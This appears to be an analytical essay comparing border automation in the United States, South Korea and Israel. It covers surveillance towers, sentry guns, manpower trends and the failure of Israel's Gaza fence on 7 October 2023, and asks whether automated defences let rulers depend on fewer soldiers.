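There is often no agent nearby. The Border Patrol had 1,948 agents for almost 4,000 miles of border with Canada at the end of fiscal 2024. If they work 40-hour weeks, about 460 are on duty at any moment, or one for every eight or nine miles, and some of those are supervising or doing paperwork.

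The US Border Patrol is still studying the market for drones that might keep a group in sight until agents arrive, and has not decided to buy any, according to Rahman (2026), *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*. Procurement records from November 2026 describe drones that would take off from a dock within five minutes of a tower's alert, follow people and send video to agents, much as police drones do in American cities.

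### How well the towers work

GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) counts 803 towers on the American borders, and officials plan to add 1,497 to reach 2,300 by March 2034. (Another passage gives the current number as 830, probably by mistake, since only 803 fits the planned total.) Only some of the towers are autonomous so far. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* reports that CBP has deployed more than 350 standard-range AI towers from the American defence company Anduril. In March, Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) described plans to add AI to 148 older towers during the year and to build 50 new ones.

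The programme's three performance requirements cover detection, availability and data transmission. The existing towers met all three, according to GAO, but testing of future deployments had not begun. None of the requirements measures how often an alert leads to an arrest or a rescue. GAO also found that the programme had operated since 2022 without approved goals for its cost, schedule and performance.

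This gap dates back to at least 2017, when GAO concluded that CBP, after spending more than a billion dollars on such technology, was "not yet positioned to fully quantify the impact" (quoted by EFF). Reason (2024) reported that GAO was still asking for performance measures seven years later. So CBP has no good public estimate of how many agents' work a tower does.

The towers also break down. In the Canadian border's Detroit sector, one type of camera worked 90% of the time in fiscal 2021 but only 76% in fiscal 2024. In the Swanton sector, the figure fell from 98% to 86%. Officials blamed old cameras and a manufacturer's delay in replacing them. In October 2024 NBC News reported that, according to an internal Border Patrol memo, about 150 of 500 tower cameras on the Mexican border were out of order.

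MIT Technology Review found more serious failures when its reporters compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of almost 600 towers. More than 1,050 people had died within range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026, according to a summary of the findings in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). One was José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico in April 2024. O'Donnell and Guo (2026) write in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* that he walked within range of three new towers. Landfill workers noticed him before the Border Patrol did, and he died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower.

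Anduril points out that a death within range doesn't prove that a tower failed. A hill or a row of bushes can hide a person, although the investigation found that most of the deaths were outside the towers' blind spots. There is also no matching count of people whom agents rescued because of an alert. But current and former agents said that the software sometimes mistook groups of people for cattle, and that agents were sometimes too busy to respond to an alert. The design makes both failures likely. Mistaking people for cattle is harder to catch, because the tower sends no alert and so no agent can correct the label.

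### More towers and more officers

The 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, gave CBP $6.168 billion for border technology. It barred spending on surveillance towers that the agency had not tested and accepted as autonomous, according to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025). American weapons policy, by contrast, requires human judgment. The Intercept's *Trump’s Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025) reported that only Anduril's towers qualified at first. GAO expects three companies to compete for later orders.

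CBP expects to spend about $1 billion from the law on towers, roughly ten times their regular fiscal 2025 budget, which FedScoop reports as nearly $102 million. The money may still not cover the whole plan. Anduril's latest contract is worth $363 million for more than 200 long-range towers, or up to $1.8 million each. At that price, 1,497 towers would cost about $2.7 billion.

People cost far more than the towers. Underwood (2025), in *DHS-Related Provisions in Public Law 119-21 (the “One Big Beautiful Bill Act”)*, calculates that the law gave the Department of Homeland Security almost $200 billion, so the towers' share is about half a percent. CBP got over $2 billion for recruitment and retention bonuses alone, twice what it expects to spend on towers. The White House's *Permanently Secures Our Borders* (2025) promised Border Patrol agents and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers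 an extra $10,000 a year for four years. In June 2026 Congress passed the Secure America Act, which provides another $69.5 billion through fiscal 2029, according to Identity Week.

The administration planned to use the 2025 money to hire about 10,000 ICE officers, 3,000 Border Patrol agents and 5,000 customs officers. In January 2026 the department announced that ICE had recruited more than 12,000 officers and agents, raising their number from 10,000 to 22,000. The Border Patrol has grown alongside its technology for decades. It had about 4,100 agents in 1992, 9,200 in 2000, a peak of 21,444 in 2011, and between 19,000 and 20,000 for most of the following decade.

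The Canadian border is a partial exception, as GAO's figures show. (The totals for towers and sensors are sums of its lists for the eight sectors.)

| Canadian border | End of fiscal 2019 | End of fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera towers | 89 | 117 |
| Ground sensors | 3,542 | 4,992 |
| Agents authorised | 2,306 | 2,512 |
| Agents employed | 2,073 | 1,948 |
| Apprehensions during the year | 6,618 | 24,968 |

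The number of agents fell by 6% while the number of sensors rose by 41%. The Border Patrol wanted more agents there but could not fill the posts, partly because housing is expensive and partly because headquarters had cut the money for relocating staff. The fall therefore does not show that sensors replaced agents. Arrests per agent quadrupled because many more people crossed.

The new equipment also needed specialists in control rooms to monitor the cameras and sensors, answer agents' radio calls and write intelligence reports. At the end of fiscal 2024, 88 of the 115 posts for these specialists were filled. With shifts around the clock, that leaves about 21 people on duty at a time for 117 towers and nearly 5,000 sensors. Officials in three sectors said their staff could not monitor everything. Only three of the towers were autonomous, so the planned upgrades could considerably reduce the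 specialists' workload.

Officials told Fortune (2026) that the technology frees agents for other tasks. Agents have had time for other tasks anyway, because crossings are at their lowest in decades, and new policies probably did more than towers to reduce them. Rahman gives 98,708 apprehensions on the Mexican border in fiscal 2026, or about five for each Border Patrol agent. A government that needs fewer agents at the border can use them elsewhere, and since June 2025 the administration has sent some to Los Angeles, Chicago and other cities to carry out immigration raids.

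### Sentry guns in the Korean demilitarised zone

In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a fixed robot with cameras, a machine gun, a microphone and a loudspeaker. It was meant for the demilitarised zone, a strip four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. The robot could detect and follow a person, demand a password and sound an alarm. The zone suits such a machine because almost no civilians live there, which reduces the need to distinguish them from soldiers.

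It is less clear whether the robot could fire by itself. *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a 2008 report for the US Navy by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, described it as having an automatic mode. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the robots could watch automatically but could not automatically fire at what they detected. Both statements could be true if the company had built the function and then removed or locked it.

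The only use that officials confirmed was a trial at one guard post. The South Korean army installed two sentry robots there in the summer of 2010 and planned to test them until the end of the year, AFP reported. If an operator could not identify an intruder through the camera and loudspeaker, the operator could order the robot to shoot. South Korea has not announced a general deployment since, and there is no confirmed case of one of these robots shooting an intruder.

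Another Korean company, DoDAAM, sold a larger gun abroad, the Super aEgis II, which could find its own targets. DoDAAM's engineers told Simon Parkin of the BBC in 2015 that the first version could also fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards, so an operator now had to enter a password and give permission to shoot. The company listed the royal palace in Abu Dhabi among the places that used the gun.

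Automated sensors are much more common than automated guns on the Korean border, and they have the same weakness as American towers. In November 2020 a North Korean man climbed the southern fence without setting off its alarm, because a screw in the sensor had come loose, and soldiers took about 14 hours to find him. On 1 January 2022 he climbed the fence again to go home. The alarm worked and cameras recorded him, but the soldiers who went to the fence saw nothing wrong and left. Nearly three hours passed before anyone noticed him on a thermal camera, and he got away.

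### An army that shrinks with the birth rate

South Korea conscripts men at about 20, so the size of its army depends on how many boys were born two decades earlier. Births have fallen for most of that time, and in 2023 the fertility rate was 0.72 children per woman, the lowest of any country. The figures below come from the defence ministry's white papers, except the one for 2025, which the lawmaker Choo Mi-ae obtained from the ministry.

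| Year | Active troops |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 674,000 |
| 2016 | 625,000 |
| 2018 | 599,000 |
| 2020 | 555,000 |
| 2022 | 500,000 |
| 2025 (July) | 450,000 |

South Korea's armed forces shrank by a quarter between 2018 and 2025, a much larger fall than any drone or robot has caused. According to Choo's report, they were 50,000 troops short of what the country needs for its defence. Part of the fall came from the government's decision to cut army service from 21 months to 18, which alone reduces the number of conscripts serving at any time by a seventh. But the number of 20-year-old men also fell by 30% between 2019 and 2025, and researchers at the state-funded Korea Institute for Defense Analyses expect the forces to drop below 400,000 troops before 2040.

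The ministry wants machines to fill some of the gap. Its March 2023 plan, Defence Innovation 4.0, would start with AI surveillance at frontline posts and on the coast, then combine soldiers with uncrewed vehicles and drones that would gradually become more autonomous. President Lee Jae Myung argued in September 2025 that 50 soldiers with combat robots and autonomous drones could handle a far larger enemy. That same month, his defence minister announced a plan to train "500,000 drone warriors" by teaching all conscripts to fly drones, which would give every soldier a machine without reducing the number of soldiers.

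South Korea's army shrank before it deployed autonomous systems in large numbers, which it has yet to do. If it does, the government might not have to lengthen service or conscript women, so the systems could reduce the army's need for people even though they did not cause the decline.

A smaller army would hardly have made it more difficult for President Yoon to attempt martial law in December 2024. The soldiers he used would make up only 0.35% of a force of 450,000, and the special forces he relied on include many career soldiers. Even if the military lost another 100,000 conscripts, a president would still have enough soldiers for the same attempt.

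### The fence around Gaza

In December 2021 Israel completed a barrier of about 65 kilometres along its border with Gaza. It has a six-metre steel fence, an underground wall with sensors to detect tunnels, radars and hundreds of cameras. It also has towers with remote-controlled machine guns, a system the army calls Roeh-Yoreh ("sees-shoots"). Soldiers in control rooms, most of them young women doing their national service, watched the screens and could fire the guns once an officer approved. The guns did not choose their own targets, so the decision share was zero.

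The barrier let the army keep fewer soldiers on the border. Israel Ziv, a retired general who once commanded the division responsible for Gaza, told *The New York Times* in October 2023 that the cuts had seemed reasonable because people thought nothing could get through the fence. The army also needed troops in the West Bank, where violence was rising. Israeli media reported that two commando companies moved there from the Gaza border two days before the attack, and other soldiers were at home for a holiday.

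The fence was only one of several causes of these moves. Israel's leaders also believed that Hamas did not want a war. The fence made it easier to act on that belief, since a commander who took a company off the line could point to the cameras and guns that remained.

### How attackers disabled it on 7 October 2023

Hamas began its attack with a heavy rocket barrage at about 6:30 a.m., which sent soldiers into shelters. Small drones dropped explosives on the remotely fired guns, the cameras, and the communications masts that linked them to the control rooms. Snipers shot at other cameras. Once much of the system was disabled, fighters blew holes in the fence or cut through it, and bulldozers widened the gaps.

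The Israeli army published the main findings of its inquiries in February 2025. It estimated that about 5,000 people crossed from Gaza in three waves, greatly outnumbering the soldiers on the border. The army had prepared for a raid by a few dozen fighters at a handful of points. It admitted that it had relied too much on the barrier and misjudged Hamas's intentions, and that the attackers had defeated its Gaza Division for several hours. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages.

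The Nahal Oz base, less than a kilometre from the fence, controlled the guns and cameras for a stretch of border, but few soldiers were guarding the base itself. The attackers killed 53 soldiers there, set fire to the control room and abducted seven of the unarmed women who had been watching the cameras.

Better sensors would probably not have prevented this. The women at the screens had reported for months that Hamas was practising attacks on a model of the fence, and their superiors dismissed the reports. More than a year before the attack, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan to begin with rockets, and with drones that would destroy the cameras and remotely fired guns. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that officers had judged the plan too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. The army also had software, such as Lavender's forerunners, that listed members of Hamas, but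 officers could not tell from a list of members when they would attack.

In November 2025 a panel of former officers led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries, rejected several as inadequate and called for a broader investigation. The army's account of its own failure may therefore be incomplete.

It is unclear whether guns that chose their own targets would have stopped the attackers at the fence. They could have kept firing after the communications masts fell, which the remotely operated guns couldn't do, but the drones also hit the guns themselves. With no human checking their targets, they might also have shot farmers, or soldiers coming to help. Since the attack the army has gone back to relying on people, though in 2025 it said it was short of about 12,000 soldiers.

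### Three reasons to automate a border

The United States uses automation to extend its reach along the border, and it saves the fewest personnel of the three countries. Sentinel Colorado reports that CBP will use sensors and towers instead of a wall on about 535 miles of the Mexican border where the terrain is too rough to build. Few agents patrolled that land before, so the towers replace few people, and each new alert gives an agent another place to check. In South Korea, machines may fill posts that would otherwise stand empty. Israel is the only one of the three where confidence in machines helped to justify moving soldiers already at the border, and the army did not send them home permanently.

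A ruler who wanted to depend on fewer soldiers would have to replace them with machines, as Israel did along its fence, but on a larger scale. Israel's experience should worry him, because machines that share a few masts and control rooms can all fail at once, while soldiers in separate places rarely do. Hamas had to study the fence for years to learn where the masts and control rooms were, but a ruler's own technicians would already know. Each gun he installs may remove a soldier who could refuse to fire, but the technicians could switch that gun off.

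The ruler's opponents would often be much weaker than Hamas, though. Unarmed protesters have no explosives, and the older fence held against them. Israeli soldiers killed 183 people with live ammunition when large crowds protested along it in 2018, according to a UN commission of inquiry. The army had no difficulty finding snipers, who did most of the shooting. Remotely fired guns could have done much of it with fewer soldiers, and the crowds would have had little means of disabling them. An automated fence is therefore more dangerous to unarmed people than to an organised enemy or part of the ruler's own army.

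When the automated border defences failed on 7 October, off-duty soldiers, police officers, local guards and retired generals drove towards the fighting, many without orders, and saved what they could. The army called up about 300,000 reservists in the following days. These people came because they wanted to defend their country. A ruler who had automated his defences because he didn't trust his soldiers would have nobody so willing to call on.
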